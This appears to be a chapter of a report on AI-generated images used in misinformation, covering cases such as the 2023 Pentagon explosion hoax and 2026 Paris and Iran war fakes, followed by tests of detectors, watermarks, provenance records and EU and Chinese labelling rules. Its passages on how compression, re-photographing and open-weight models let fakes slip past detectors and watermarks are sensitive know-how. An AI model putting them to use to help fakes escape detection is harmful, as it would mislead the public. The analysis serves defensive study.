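On the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts shared a picture of black smoke beside a large building and said it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. There had been no explosion. Hetzner (2023) reported in *Pentagon attack hoax that triggered brief market selloff* that nobody knew who had made the picture or why.

The fake was poor, and Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at Berkeley, listed its faults in an Associated Press fact-check carried by the Dumas Clarion. The grass and the concrete faded into each other, a black pole stuck out of the pavement but was also part of the fence, and the windows did not match the Pentagon's. Experts took these faults as signs of an image generator, but nobody has identified which one.

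Many of the accounts that spread the picture had blue ticks, as Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023) notes. The tick once meant that Twitter had checked who owned an account, but by then anyone could buy one. One account with a tick called itself BloombergFeed but was not connected to Bloomberg News. The Russian state broadcaster RT also told its three million followers about reports of an explosion, and the story reached Indian television, according to Snopes.

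The American stock market opened at 9:30. A prominent account posted the false report of an explosion at the Pentagon at 10:06, and four minutes later the market had fallen by 0.26 per cent, according to TweakTown's *AI photo of Pentagon explosion causes panic and stock market dip*. The Associated Press put the fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at 0.3 per cent. The local fire department denied the report just before 10:30, according to Kertscher of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The dip lasted ten minutes, according to The Star's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023).

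Some retellings exaggerate how much the fake picture of a Pentagon explosion affected the stock market. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Pentagon Explosion Image Triggers Stock Market Crash* (2023) mentions panic and millions of dollars in losses. Snopes says only that the picture may have caused a slight dip, and calls claims of a massive fall untrue.

The picture may have contributed little even to the slight dip. Ten years earlier, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House, with no picture. *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015) reports that the S&P 500 lost more than $136 billion of its value within seconds. *FaNDS* (2020) gives the fall as 0.9 per cent.

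| | White House, April 2013 | Pentagon, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | Two explosions had injured President Obama | There had been an explosion near the Pentagon |
| Picture | None | Black smoke beside a building |
| Sender | The real Associated Press account, under hackers' control | A fake Bloomberg account, RT and others |
| Fall in the S&P 500 | 0.9% | About 0.3% |

The two cases show that words alone can move the market further than words with a picture, if they come from a source that traders trust. The comparison is imperfect, because an injured president is bigger news than smoke near an office building.

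Much of the trading is also automatic. Adam Kobeissi, who edits a markets newsletter, told the Associated Press that trading programs turn headlines into trades within milliseconds. Such a program would react to the words "explosion near the Pentagon" with or without a photograph. The picture may have mattered earlier, by persuading people to pass the story on. Investors were also nervous that morning because the American government was close to defaulting on its debt. The picture may therefore have caused anything from almost none of the 0.3 per cent fall to all of it.

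Hetzner notes that ten minutes would have been enough for someone to profit from the fall, if that was the plan. A picture made for this purpose only has to be believed until the first official denial, and this one was, despite its faults.

Nick Waters of the investigative group Bellingcat noticed that nobody else had posted pictures, videos or eyewitness accounts, which was a more useful clue than the faults in the image. That check is weaker now, because a forger can make several matching views of the same invented scene. It would probably still have worked at the Pentagon, because thousands of people there could have checked the claim by looking out of a window.

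### The elderly couple in Paris

The Paris picture began with a rumour on live television. On 17 October 2026, French protests over the cost of living turned into clashes and looting. Dominique Rizet, a police commentator on the news channel BFMTV, told viewers that, according to a message from a police source, attackers had robbed a couple aged about 80 near the Place de la République and left them almost naked. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026), a fact-check based on a transcript of the clip, notes that Rizet had not seen the attack and that the broadcast did not show the couple.

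The same day, the site Infos-Israel.news published a picture of an old couple in their underwear on a Paris street. Its director told the BBC that the team had made the picture with ChatGPT, without a reference image, Summers reports in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, an article for the Australian news agency AAP. The site had labelled the picture as AI content.

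Others then reposted the picture without the label. On 18 October, an account called WarMonitor3 described it as a "photo" of the police helping the couple, while other people took the masked figures nearby for the robbers. One post on X had more than 3 million views by 19 October, according to a TF1 figure cited in EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026). Far-right accounts added unsupported claims about the couple's religion and the attackers' identity. By that evening, right-wing politicians and bloggers in France, Israel and other countries had mentioned the picture in speeches, according to IsraelInfo's *Пожилая пара в нижнем белье* ("Elderly couple in their underwear").

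Fact-checkers exposed the picture within two days. OpenAI's checking tool confirmed that it came from OpenAI's software, and the picture also had visible errors. The woman was missing a finger, and two of the figures shared one pair of legs. Maldita.es' *No, esta imagen de una pareja de ancianos semidesnudos tras ser "asaltados"* (2026), from a Spanish fact-checking organisation, pointed out two heads without bodies. France 24 noticed that a bollard in the foreground was not a type usually found in Paris.

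In late 2026 a leading hosted service produced a picture with some of the same faults as the early versions of Stable Diffusion, and it still reached millions of people. Nobody needed to select or repair it first. The faults in the background did not stop it from spreading, though a cruder picture might have failed, since the couple may have looked convincing at a glance.

The fact-checkers could not determine whether the attack had happened. The Paris prosecutor's office told TF1 that it had no information to support the story. Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) found no official report of such an attack. Someone who learned that the picture was synthetic could therefore still believe the rumour without contradicting anything the fact-checkers had established.

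Summers also examined a picture that an Australian man had used in a video about the same riots. It supposedly showed Paris burning, seen from an aircraft cockpit, and the man said it looked "like the apocalypse". The picture didn't show the River Seine, which runs beside the Eiffel Tower. It contained SynthID, a watermark that Google developed and several companies use. The man's video also included the elderly couple, whose treatment he called humiliating for Western civilisation.

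### Netanyahu's whiteboard

On 14 October 2026, three days before the Paris riots, an X account posted what it called a leaked photo of Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, in front of a whiteboard showing some kind of plan involving Spain. The post asked X's chatbot, Grok, to explain Netanyahu's "master plan".

Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Netanyahu In Front Of Whiteboard Plan Involving "SPAIN"* (2026) appeared six days later. OpenAI's tool again found a watermark from OpenAI's software, and a search found no news reports of such a photograph. Lead Stories gives no figures for how far the picture spread, and does not say who made it or whether the person who posted it thought it was real. The picture may have been a joke.

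The forged picture depended on a recognisable politician and readable writing, and the Swiss team's models could not produce readable writing in 2024. A real photograph with a new caption would probably not have served the same purpose, although someone could have edited the writing onto a real whiteboard.

OpenAI's service made both this picture and the one of the elderly couple, so keeping models on a company's own computers did not prevent either. Someone could have requested an old couple in the street without mentioning a riot or a robbery. A filter can more easily recognise a picture of a serving prime minister, but that is also an ordinary request from a cartoonist or satirist. In these two cases, hosting the model mainly helped afterwards, when fact-checkers could confirm the source.

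Local authorities refuted the Pentagon story in about 20 minutes because they could see the building. Nobody could go and check Netanyahu's whiteboard, and the police cannot easily prove that a robbery did not happen. These cases suggest that a forger can delay a refutation longer by choosing an event that is hard to check than by improving the picture.

### Synthetic scenes from the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and false scenes of the war soon spread across social media. According to Brookings, an American think tank, they showed huge explosions in Tel Aviv, Iranian missiles hitting American warships, and satellite images of damaged American bases in the Gulf. Some were old footage from Ukraine or clips from video games, while others were entirely synthetic. In the first two weeks, AI-generated videos of invented attacks drew millions of views.

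Much of this material was video, so it is only partly evidence about text-to-image models. The satellite images are the clearest example of stills. They circulated on social media, where they could mislead the public directly, unlike the images in Meier's hypothetical attack on an army's supplier. Old photographs are a poor substitute for these images, because a picture of new damage at a particular base has to show that base from above.

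To estimate the scale, Brookings searched X's user-written notes. More than 5,000 notes had mentioned AI since the war began, the highest number since generative tools became widely available. In the two months before the analysis, such notes made up 7 to 8 per cent of all notes, compared with 1.5 per cent around the 2024 American election. If the share was the same during the war, X users also wrote roughly 60,000 notes that did not mention AI.

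These numbers measure how often people raised the subject of AI, and Brookings cautions that some of the posts may have been real. The search terms also included "bot" and "palm" (PaLM was a Google language model), so they could have picked up some notes about spam accounts or palm trees. Using a different method, Drolsbach and colleagues found AI-generated content in 7.3 per cent of posts with publicly visible notes between 2023 and early 2025, compared with Brookings' 1.5 per cent. The estimated share therefore depends heavily on the method. The fivefold rise within Brookings' own series is better evidence, though some of it may reflect growing suspicion rather than more fakes.

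Brookings contrasts this with the start of the Israel-Hamas war in 2023, when AI content made up only a small fraction of the misleading material. By 2026, generators were better, and Meta had followed X in relying on users to correct posts. X also pays people according to how often their posts are seen, which rewards anyone who can fake a picture of a dramatic explosion before the real pictures arrive. X announced that it would suspend people from these payments for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of the conflict without saying so. It enforces this using file metadata, which people can remove, and notes that other users have rated helpful, which are rare.

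Iran's government was much weaker than its opponents in conventional arms, and Brookings thinks it wanted to exaggerate the damage it had done and turn Americans against the war. Synthetic images were useful for this because they could show victories that had not happened. Supporters and opportunists posted similar material, so not all of it can be attributed to one covert campaign.

The chatbot Grok wrongly flagged videos of Netanyahu as deepfakes, which fed rumours about where he was. Seven months later, people asked it to explain a whiteboard, even though it was an unreliable source.

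### The graves at Minab

On the first day of the war, American strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, a port city in southern Iran. Iranian authorities put the death toll at about 170, including at least 110 schoolchildren, according to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment. When the funerals were held a few days later, Iran's foreign minister shared a picture of the rows of small graves.

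Some accounts belonging to Iran's opposition abroad immediately called the photograph AI-generated. Later checks confirmed that it was real, but by then, as Alimardani and Rigot put it, the victims had to prove that their deaths and grief were real.

The accusers only needed an audience that knew image generators existed. This is close to the liar's dividend, except that the accusers may have believed what they said. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, ordinary people with no political motive called more than a third of real photographs fake.

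Distrust of the sender probably mattered more than anything in the picture. Iran's government had spent decades lying about its own violence and dismissing evidence of it as foreign fabrication. During the attacks of June 2025, some Iranians assumed that the government was inventing or exaggerating civilian deaths, until they saw the results for themselves. They could have assumed this without having heard of AI. Alimardani and Rigot's argument that AI gives every side an excuse to dismiss evidence seems right, but their examples suggest that it mostly gives people a new reason for a distrust they already had. Nobody has measured how much AI adds to that distrust.

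Doubt can be physically dangerous in a war. In June 2025, Israel sent people in Tehran vague or inaccurate evacuation warnings, sometimes in the middle of the night. AI-generated alerts and imitations of official messages circulated alongside the real ones. Families could die if they ignored a real warning, or might flee into danger if they believed a false one. The warnings were mainly text, so better photographs would have made little difference.

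Advice about spotting fakes can harm real people. Saeed Ismail, a displaced man in his early twenties in Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family. Accounts on Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the embroidered English on his blanket was garbled. Manufacturers often put misspelt English on cheap textiles as decoration. Garbled lettering was a reasonable warning sign in 2022, but by 2026 generators could produce correctly spelt text.

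### Politicians' own synthetic pictures

Some political users of image generators act openly. In September 2026, the Russian embassy in South Africa shared an AI-generated selfie of Vladimir Putin with the leaders of other BRICS countries. Euronews' *Russia shares AI-generated Putin selfie* (2026) describes the post as part of a growing trend among politicians and public institutions, and cites researchers who think the practice can undermine public trust.

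Real photographs of such leaders together are easy to find, but the generated group selfie looked informal in a way that an official photographer might not have captured. At a pro-government rally in Tehran in April 2026, a woman held up her phone to show an AI-generated image of the new Supreme Leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, in a Revolutionary Guard uniform. A supporter can enjoy such a picture without caring whether Khamenei ever wore the uniform, much as people enjoy a painted portrait.

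Official accounts that post synthetic images may later struggle to convince people that an important photograph is real. If an embassy has shared an invented selfie, its critics can cite that selfie to dismiss its next real picture as fake. This is only a plausible guess, because no study here followed an account before and after it began posting synthetic images.

Pictures that attack a rival more often have to look like real photographs. Wu and colleagues list fabricated pictures from 2023 of Donald Trump being arrested, and more recent group portraits that falsely placed the New York politician Zohran Mamdani and other public figures with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Swiss team could not generate a picture of Putin and Kim Jong Un together without the two men merging, so the ability to make convincing group portraits helps anyone who wants to fabricate a friendship.

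### Timing, senders and expected stories

The pictures that spread furthest appeared when people wanted news and had little of it. The Pentagon picture came out during trading hours, and the Paris picture within hours of the rumour. Anyone who waited for confirmation of either would have been late with the story. A mediocre picture released at once can therefore spread further than an excellent one that takes a day to make, so a generator's speed helps more here than its realism.

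A fabricated picture can mislead viewers when a national broadcaster shows it, because they have good reason to assume that somebody there has checked it. On 4 May 2026 the French news channel CNews showed a cover of the magazine *Closer* with Yaël Braun-Pivet, president of the National Assembly, and commentators mocked her for appearing on it. The cover was synthetic, as Euronews' *French right-wing broadcaster shares fake magazine cover of French National Assembly president* (2026) explains. Braun-Pivet reported the broadcast to the regulator, and the channel corrected the error on air, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Magazine Cover Broadcast on CNews Causes Misinformation* (2026).

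Software can lend fabricated pictures the same kind of authority. People are used to treating the pictures in a map program as records of real places. Wu and colleagues report that Google removed an image generator from its map program, Google Earth, in 2026 after people began sharing misleading reconstructions made with it.

The third advantage is a story that people already expect. Someone who thought that France was collapsing needed little persuading that rioters had stripped an elderly couple. Expectation also led some of Iran's opponents to reject a real photograph, because they expected the country's foreign minister to lie. Image quality had little to do with either reaction.

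This partly supports Simon and Altay's view that demand and sources matter more than realism. Most of these pictures still had to look like photographs or printed pages at first glance, but by 2026 this was so easy to achieve that other factors decided whether a picture spread.

### What the incident record leaves out

As Wu and colleagues point out, case reports cannot measure how often such incidents happen. Fact-checkers mostly hear about pictures that have already spread, so the record contains few of the fakes that did not. A list of the synthetic pictures that spread would look the same whether they were one in ten thousand of those made or one in ten.

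Hosted models are also easier to identify than open ones. Fact-checkers could trace the pictures of the couple and the whiteboard to OpenAI because OpenAI adds a watermark and offers a tool that detects it. Someone who runs an open model at home can leave the watermark out, and fact-checkers can then say only that the picture is probably AI-generated. The two confirmed OpenAI cases show that a forger does not need an open model, but they are not evidence that forgers avoid open models.

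Effects are even harder to establish. The Pentagon picture is unusual because stock prices provide a minute-by-minute record of how investors behaved. Nobody has a similar record of what people believed about Paris. The French government announced local curfews on 19 October, while the picture was still spreading, but a weekend of real rioting was reason enough for them. To find out what the picture added, researchers would have needed to compare people who saw it with people who only heard Rizet's rumour.

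## Tests of detectors, watermarks and provenance records

Fact-checkers could trace the pictures of the Paris couple and Netanyahu's whiteboard to OpenAI because the company had hidden a watermark in both. Many synthetic images have no watermark, and for those, fact-checkers and platforms can use a detector. Detectors can be almost perfect on images like those in their training data but almost useless on others.

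### How a detector learns

A detector takes an image and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the image is to be synthetic. Most detectors are neural networks. Developers train the network on many labelled photographs and synthetic images, adjusting its parameters until synthetic images score high and photographs score low. Users then choose a cut-off, often 0.5, above which an image counts as synthetic.

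The network has to learn how the two groups differ. One likely difference comes from the decoder in a latent diffusion model, which turns each cell of a small array into a block of pixels. This can leave faint, regular patterns that a camera would not produce. Some detectors look for such traces in textures, in small patches or in how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel. Others, such as DIRE, use a diffusion model to reproduce the image, and the reproduction is more accurate if a diffusion model made the original.

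A detector can also learn a difference between real and synthetic images that has nothing to do with image generators. Livernoche and colleagues left photographs smaller than 512 × 512 pixels out of the OpenFake dataset because compression artifacts in them made detection artificially easy. A detector trained on such data might learn to treat compression as a sign that an image is real, and then miss compressed synthetic images.

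### New generators

OpenFake contains about 963,000 synthetic images and 3 million photographs. The synthetic images come from open and hosted models up to 2025, including FLUX, Midjourney 7, GPT Image 1 and Imagen 4, and from ten variants that hobbyists fine-tuned. Livernoche and colleagues trained the same type of network on OpenFake and two older collections, so any difference in the results comes from the training data.

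| Images tested | Trained on OpenFake (2025) | Trained on GenImage (2023) | Trained on Semi-Truths (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, caught | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Midjourney 6, caught | 100% | 9.0% | 94.9% |
| Grok 2, caught | 100% | 14.2% | 96.3% |
| Photographs in the OpenFake test, wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 4.5% | 31.1% |
| Synthetic images from the Canadian election, caught | 86.5% | 4.3% | 90.8% |
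| Real images from the Canadian election, wrongly flagged | 2.4% | 0.2% | 78.0% |

The detector trained on GenImage caught 82 per cent of the synthetic images in the OpenFake test but only 4 per cent of those posted during the election. A fact-checker using it would have seen nearly every image labelled real. The detector trained on Semi-Truths, a collection of partly edited pictures, caught most of the election fakes because it labelled nearly every image fake.

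An old detector sometimes catches more images from a newer generator than from an older one. The GenImage version caught 95 per cent of images from Midjourney 7, compared with 9 per cent from Midjourney 6. The traces a generator leaves in its images depend on how it works, so users can't predict from its release date whether a detector will catch them.

Training a detector on a wide range of images helps it catch images from generators it has never seen. The version trained on OpenFake caught 99 per cent of images from Ideogram 2.0 and all of those from Lumina, although neither generator was in its training data. Its weakest result was 70 per cent, for Recraft v3. Livernoche and colleagues think that different generators share some subtle artifacts. If so, new variants of open-weight models may still leave traces that existing detectors can pick up.

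A detector's training data has to stay current. To collect new examples, Livernoche and colleagues built an online game in which players try to fool the detector with synthetic images. The team adds successful fakes to the dataset and periodically retrains the detector on them. A detector last trained in late 2025 would have had no examples from models released in autumn 2026, and the published results do not show how well it would detect their images.

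### After sharing and re-photographing

Most test images come straight from the generator, but fact-checkers usually get copies that several people have already shared. For *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, a team from several Chinese universities collected 10,000 photographs and 10,000 synthetic images of war, disasters, politics, everyday life and other subjects. They sent each picture two to six times through services such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Facebook and X. They also made copies by scanning a printout, or by photographing a printout, a screen or a projection.

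The team tested 17 detectors and 10 vision-language models on all three versions. It gave nearly all the detectors extra training on part of the same dataset, so the conditions were fairly favourable.

| Software | Caught, original files | Caught, after sharing | Caught, after scanning or re-photographing | Original photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5% | 92.8% | 64.3% | 4.5% |
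| DIRE | 89.7% | 90.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| SAFE | 98.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 11.8% |
| AIDE | 79.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 79.4% | 69.2% | 7.3% |

Of the 17 detectors, SAFE was the best at detecting synthetic images in their original form, but it detected almost none after ordinary sharing, probably because it relies on fine detail that compression destroys. DIRE still worked after sharing but failed on pictures taken of other pictures. AIDE was the least affected by these changes, probably because it also uses the content of the image, but it wrongly flagged a fifth of the real photographs as synthetic. DRCT-ConvB had the highest accuracy across all three versions of the images, at 89.6 per cent.

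A detector usually labels an image real when the traces it depends on are lost. SAFE correctly labelled 99 per cent of photographs real after sharing, up from 88 per cent before, because it was labelling almost every image real. A verdict of "probably real" on a picture from a messaging app may therefore mean only that compression has removed the evidence.

### Vision-language models and portraits

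General-purpose vision-language models are an alternative to purpose-built detectors, and they improved quickly in 2026. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, a Korean team tested 19 of them on the portraits that Kim and Kim had shown to people. Each model saw four labelled examples and then judged 198 pictures one at a time. A third of the pictures were photographs, and the rest came from ChatGPT-4o or Imagen 3.

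The best of the 14 models tested in June 2026 scored about 87 per cent, roughly the same as people in their twenties and thirties. The team tested five newer models about four weeks later. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol scored 92.8 per cent, compared with 88.5 per cent for people in their twenties. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 correctly identified all 132 synthetic portraits but labelled 22.7 per cent of the photographs as fake, so its overall score was 88.6 per cent.

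The model claude-fable-5 had the highest sensitivity, a measure that excludes bias, with a d′ of 3.41 compared with 3.13 for gpt-5.6-sol and about 2.4 for young adults. Its bias matters a lot when fakes are rare. If 50 of 1,000 portraits were synthetic, it would catch all 50 but also flag about 216 photographs, so only 19 per cent of the portraits it flagged would be synthetic. gpt-5.6-sol, which flags portraits less readily, would catch about 44 and wrongly flag about 14, raising that share to 75 per cent. The 75 per cent figure is uncertain because it is based on a single error among 66 photographs.

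A stricter cut-off for calling a picture fake would prevent most of these errors. Claude-fable-5 distinguishes fakes from photographs well enough that it could in principle catch about 89 per cent of the fakes while wrongly flagging only 1.5 per cent of photographs. But people using a chatbot get an answer in words, and may not know whether the model tends to answer "fake" or "real". This tendency varied widely across the 19 models. Claude-opus-4.8 labelled 87 per cent of its pictures as fake, while llama-4-maverick caught only 9 per cent of the ChatGPT portraits.

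The models also gave a confidence rating with each answer. Most of the June models were overconfident, by as much as 29 percentage points, and were hardly more confident when right than when wrong. The July leaders were much better. The average confidence of gpt-5.6-sol was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and both leaders were about nine points more confident when right than when wrong.

The models' answers were less consistent than those ratings might suggest. The team repeated the test five times with different labelled examples, and on average a model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the pictures. Claude-fable-5 changed its answers on the fewest pictures, 11 per cent. Some of the changes were random variation between runs. On one repeat, gpt-5.6-sol's score fell to 84.5 per cent, about the average for people of all ages.

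The models' explanations were also unreliable. The models often mentioned overly smooth skin, and when they did, they were 24 points more accurate than usual on synthetic portraits but 78 points less accurate on photographs. They tended to mention smooth skin whenever they answered "AI", so the explanation gives a fact-checker little evidence beyond the verdict itself.

### Why portraits gave better results than everyday scenes

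These results seem to conflict with those of Tan and colleagues, who tested four vision-language models and found that they detected only 44 per cent of synthetic images on average, and 6 per cent of those from the hardest generator. The models in the portrait test were mostly newer, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Alibaba's Qwen3-VL was tested in both experiments. It scored 87 per cent on the portraits but detected 32 per cent of Tan and colleagues' synthetic images.

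Qwen3-VL was much worse at telling the everyday pictures apart, and excessive caution doesn't explain the gap either. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, it ranked a synthetic image above a photograph only 61 per cent of the time, a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off. Its d′ of 2.42 on portraits would correspond to about 96 per cent.

The pictures themselves are probably the main reason for the gap, since people also did far better on the portraits. Some of Tan and colleagues' generators were newer than Kim and Kim's, and the prompts asked for the flaws of a casual snapshot, so the images had less of the polish that can reveal a generated picture. The four labelled examples may also have helped with the portraits, but probably not enough to account for the gap, since examples and a better prompt raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy by only about three points in the Chinese team's tests.

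The portraits had also been online since August 2025, in files whose arrangement revealed which were synthetic, so some of the models could have been trained on them. The July results are good evidence that software can now outperform people on one kind of picture from 2025. Nobody seems to have tested the same models on Tan and colleagues' images, which would be a harder and more useful test.

The three older, purpose-built detectors failed in Tan and colleagues' experiment, as one would expect from the GenImage result. Their failure is weak evidence of how a detector with up-to-date training data would perform.

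### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark avoids guesswork if the company whose model generates the image cooperates. Google's SynthID slightly changes pixel values in a way that people cannot see but matching software can detect. Google uses it in its Nano Banana models. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI combines SynthID with a provenance record and offers a tool that checks for both.

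Finding the watermark is good evidence that a participating company's model made or altered the file. In July 2026, the watermark helped fact-checkers debunk a fake photograph of an American senator in hospital. But it does not show how much of a picture is synthetic. It could appear on a picture of an invented street battle or on a genuine photograph with a lamp-post removed.

Finding no watermark shows very little about where a picture came from. The picture may be a photograph, the output of a generator that doesn't add watermarks, or a copy too damaged to check.

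Under the C2PA standard, software attaches a provenance record to the image file, listing statements such as which program created the image and what edits followed. The software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image, and signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature and the hash. If both are valid, the file has not changed since it was signed, and the statements come from whoever holds the key. The check does not show that the statements are true, so believing them requires trusting the signer.

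A screenshot creates a new file without the provenance record, but a watermark can survive because the screenshot copies the pixels. Fact-checkers found watermarks in pictures that had already circulated on social media, including the one of Paris burning, so ordinary reposting does not always destroy them. How often they survive is less clear. Wu and colleagues advise anyone who relies on these signals to test them against cropping, recompression and messaging apps, and want developers to publish survival rates. They also cite research showing that a determined attacker can defeat watermarks.

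Neither signal can show that an event happened. A camera could attach a valid record to a photograph of a staged scene, or to a photograph of a flood that someone reposts as news three years later. The record might expose the false date if it survives and somebody checks it.

### What changes with open weights

The user of an open-weight model decides whether a picture gets a watermark or a provenance record. The developer can include a marking step in the download but cannot make anyone use it.

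A developer could instead train the model to mark everything it generates, so that there is no separate marking step for users to skip. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* describes a European proposal of this kind from December 2025. This approach would make marking the default for people who use the model as supplied, probably the majority. But users can also change the weights, and many models that don't mark their images are already on people's computers.

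Marking therefore works best on people who don't mind being identified or haven't thought about it. That still covers many cases, as the Paris couple showed. The risk is that the public will start to treat unmarked pictures as genuine. Experiments on labels have found a similar effect, and operators with open models would benefit from it most.

### Disclosure rules in the European Union and China

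Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, to mark synthetic output so that software can recognise it. Deployers, who use the systems, must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), an American law firm. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The transition period has only just ended, so it is too early to judge the effect on what people see online.

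The code of practice that accompanies the law is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies that sign it can show compliance by following its measures, while others have to justify the measures they use instead. Signatories generally have to combine several kinds of marking, which makes sense because a file can easily lose its provenance record. They must also give users a way to check whether content is AI-generated, normally for free, according to the Portuguese law firm PLMJ.

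According to William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, a law firm's briefing that seems to describe the May draft of the Commission's guidelines, open-source systems remain fully subject to Article 50. A company that builds a picture app on downloaded weights must therefore mark the app's output.

Marking obligations are weaker for a developer that publishes only the model. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* notes that such developers may join the code voluntarily and that the code encourages them to build in marking. Downloads often include the software needed to run the model, so the line between a model and a system may be unclear. This is an important gap for influence operations, because a covert operator can take the bare model and will not voluntarily take on a provider's legal obligations.

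The law also exempts purely personal use. The draft guidelines interpreted this narrowly, so someone who publicly posted a deepfake of a mayor could not claim the exemption. This reading covers ordinary users who can be identified but does little about an anonymous account run from another continent.

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. According to Wu and colleagues, the rules require both visible and hidden labels, and apply to services that distribute synthetic content as well as those that generate it. Covering distributors should help with pictures from open models, since a platform may be able to label pictures that their makers left unlabelled. A Chinese enforcement campaign in 2026 penalised about 49,000 accounts, but that total covers many kinds of illegal information and doesn't measure how well the labelling rules work.

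### The bridge in Chongqing

In 2026 someone in China posted a fabricated video of a bridge collapsing in Chongqing, with a label saying that AI had generated it. Wu and colleagues report that the authorities still detained the publisher for six days because the post raised a false alarm about an emergency.

The label was accurate, although the claim was false. Someone with family in Chongqing might overlook a small label, or understandably take it to mean that AI had illustrated a real disaster, since news sites do use synthetic pictures that way. To find out whether the bridge was still standing, people had to ask someone who could see it or find a report from the local authorities.

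The opposite combination, a real photograph with a false caption, is at least as common. An accurate provenance record would confirm that such a picture came from a camera, and rules about synthetic content do not apply to it.

### Real photographs called fake

A detector's false alarm can discredit a witness and give anyone who wants to deny an event apparent scientific support. Even a low error rate produces many false alarms on a large platform. At the OpenFake detector's false-alarm rate of 2.4 per cent, a platform that checked 10 million genuine photographs a day would wrongly flag about 240,000 of them.

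Some software wrongly flags genuine pictures more often after they have been copied. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the original photographs but 23 per cent of those that had been scanned or re-photographed. A witness who has only a photograph of someone else's screen would be among the people most likely to be falsely accused.

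Someone who wants a real photograph to look fake can also try several detectors and publish only the result that suits them. Eleven of the 17 detectors in the same tests wrongly flagged more than 10 per cent of the original photographs. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 5 per cent of photographs and made their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one would flag a given photograph would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Real detectors share some mistakes, which would lower the figure, but a single screenshot of a detector's result is still poor evidence.

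The public may be ready to believe a verdict that a picture is AI-generated. The Chinese team asked participants what they would guess when they couldn't decide about a picture. Of those who had judged scenes such as wars, disasters and political events, 89 per cent said they would guess AI-generated, compared with 70 per cent of those who had judged everyday scenes. Participants were less suspicious in the test itself than these answers suggest. Before seeing any examples, the first group called between 16 and 35 per cent of photographs fake, depending on how the pictures had been copied.

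A detector's cut-off should therefore depend on how it is used. A fact-checker who will go on to look for witnesses and other photographs can use a detector that flags images readily, because a false alarm wastes only some time. Automatic labels need much more caution. YouTube began applying them to undisclosed synthetic videos in May 2026, and Wu and colleagues found users worrying about false labels on ordinary edits and about how to appeal.

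Provenance records could help defend genuine photographs if the camera signed the picture and the record survived. A signed original of the photograph of the graves at Minab would have helped rebut the claim that AI had made it. Critics who distrusted Iran's government could still have disputed who was buried there, and settling that would have required names, hospital records and people who knew the children.
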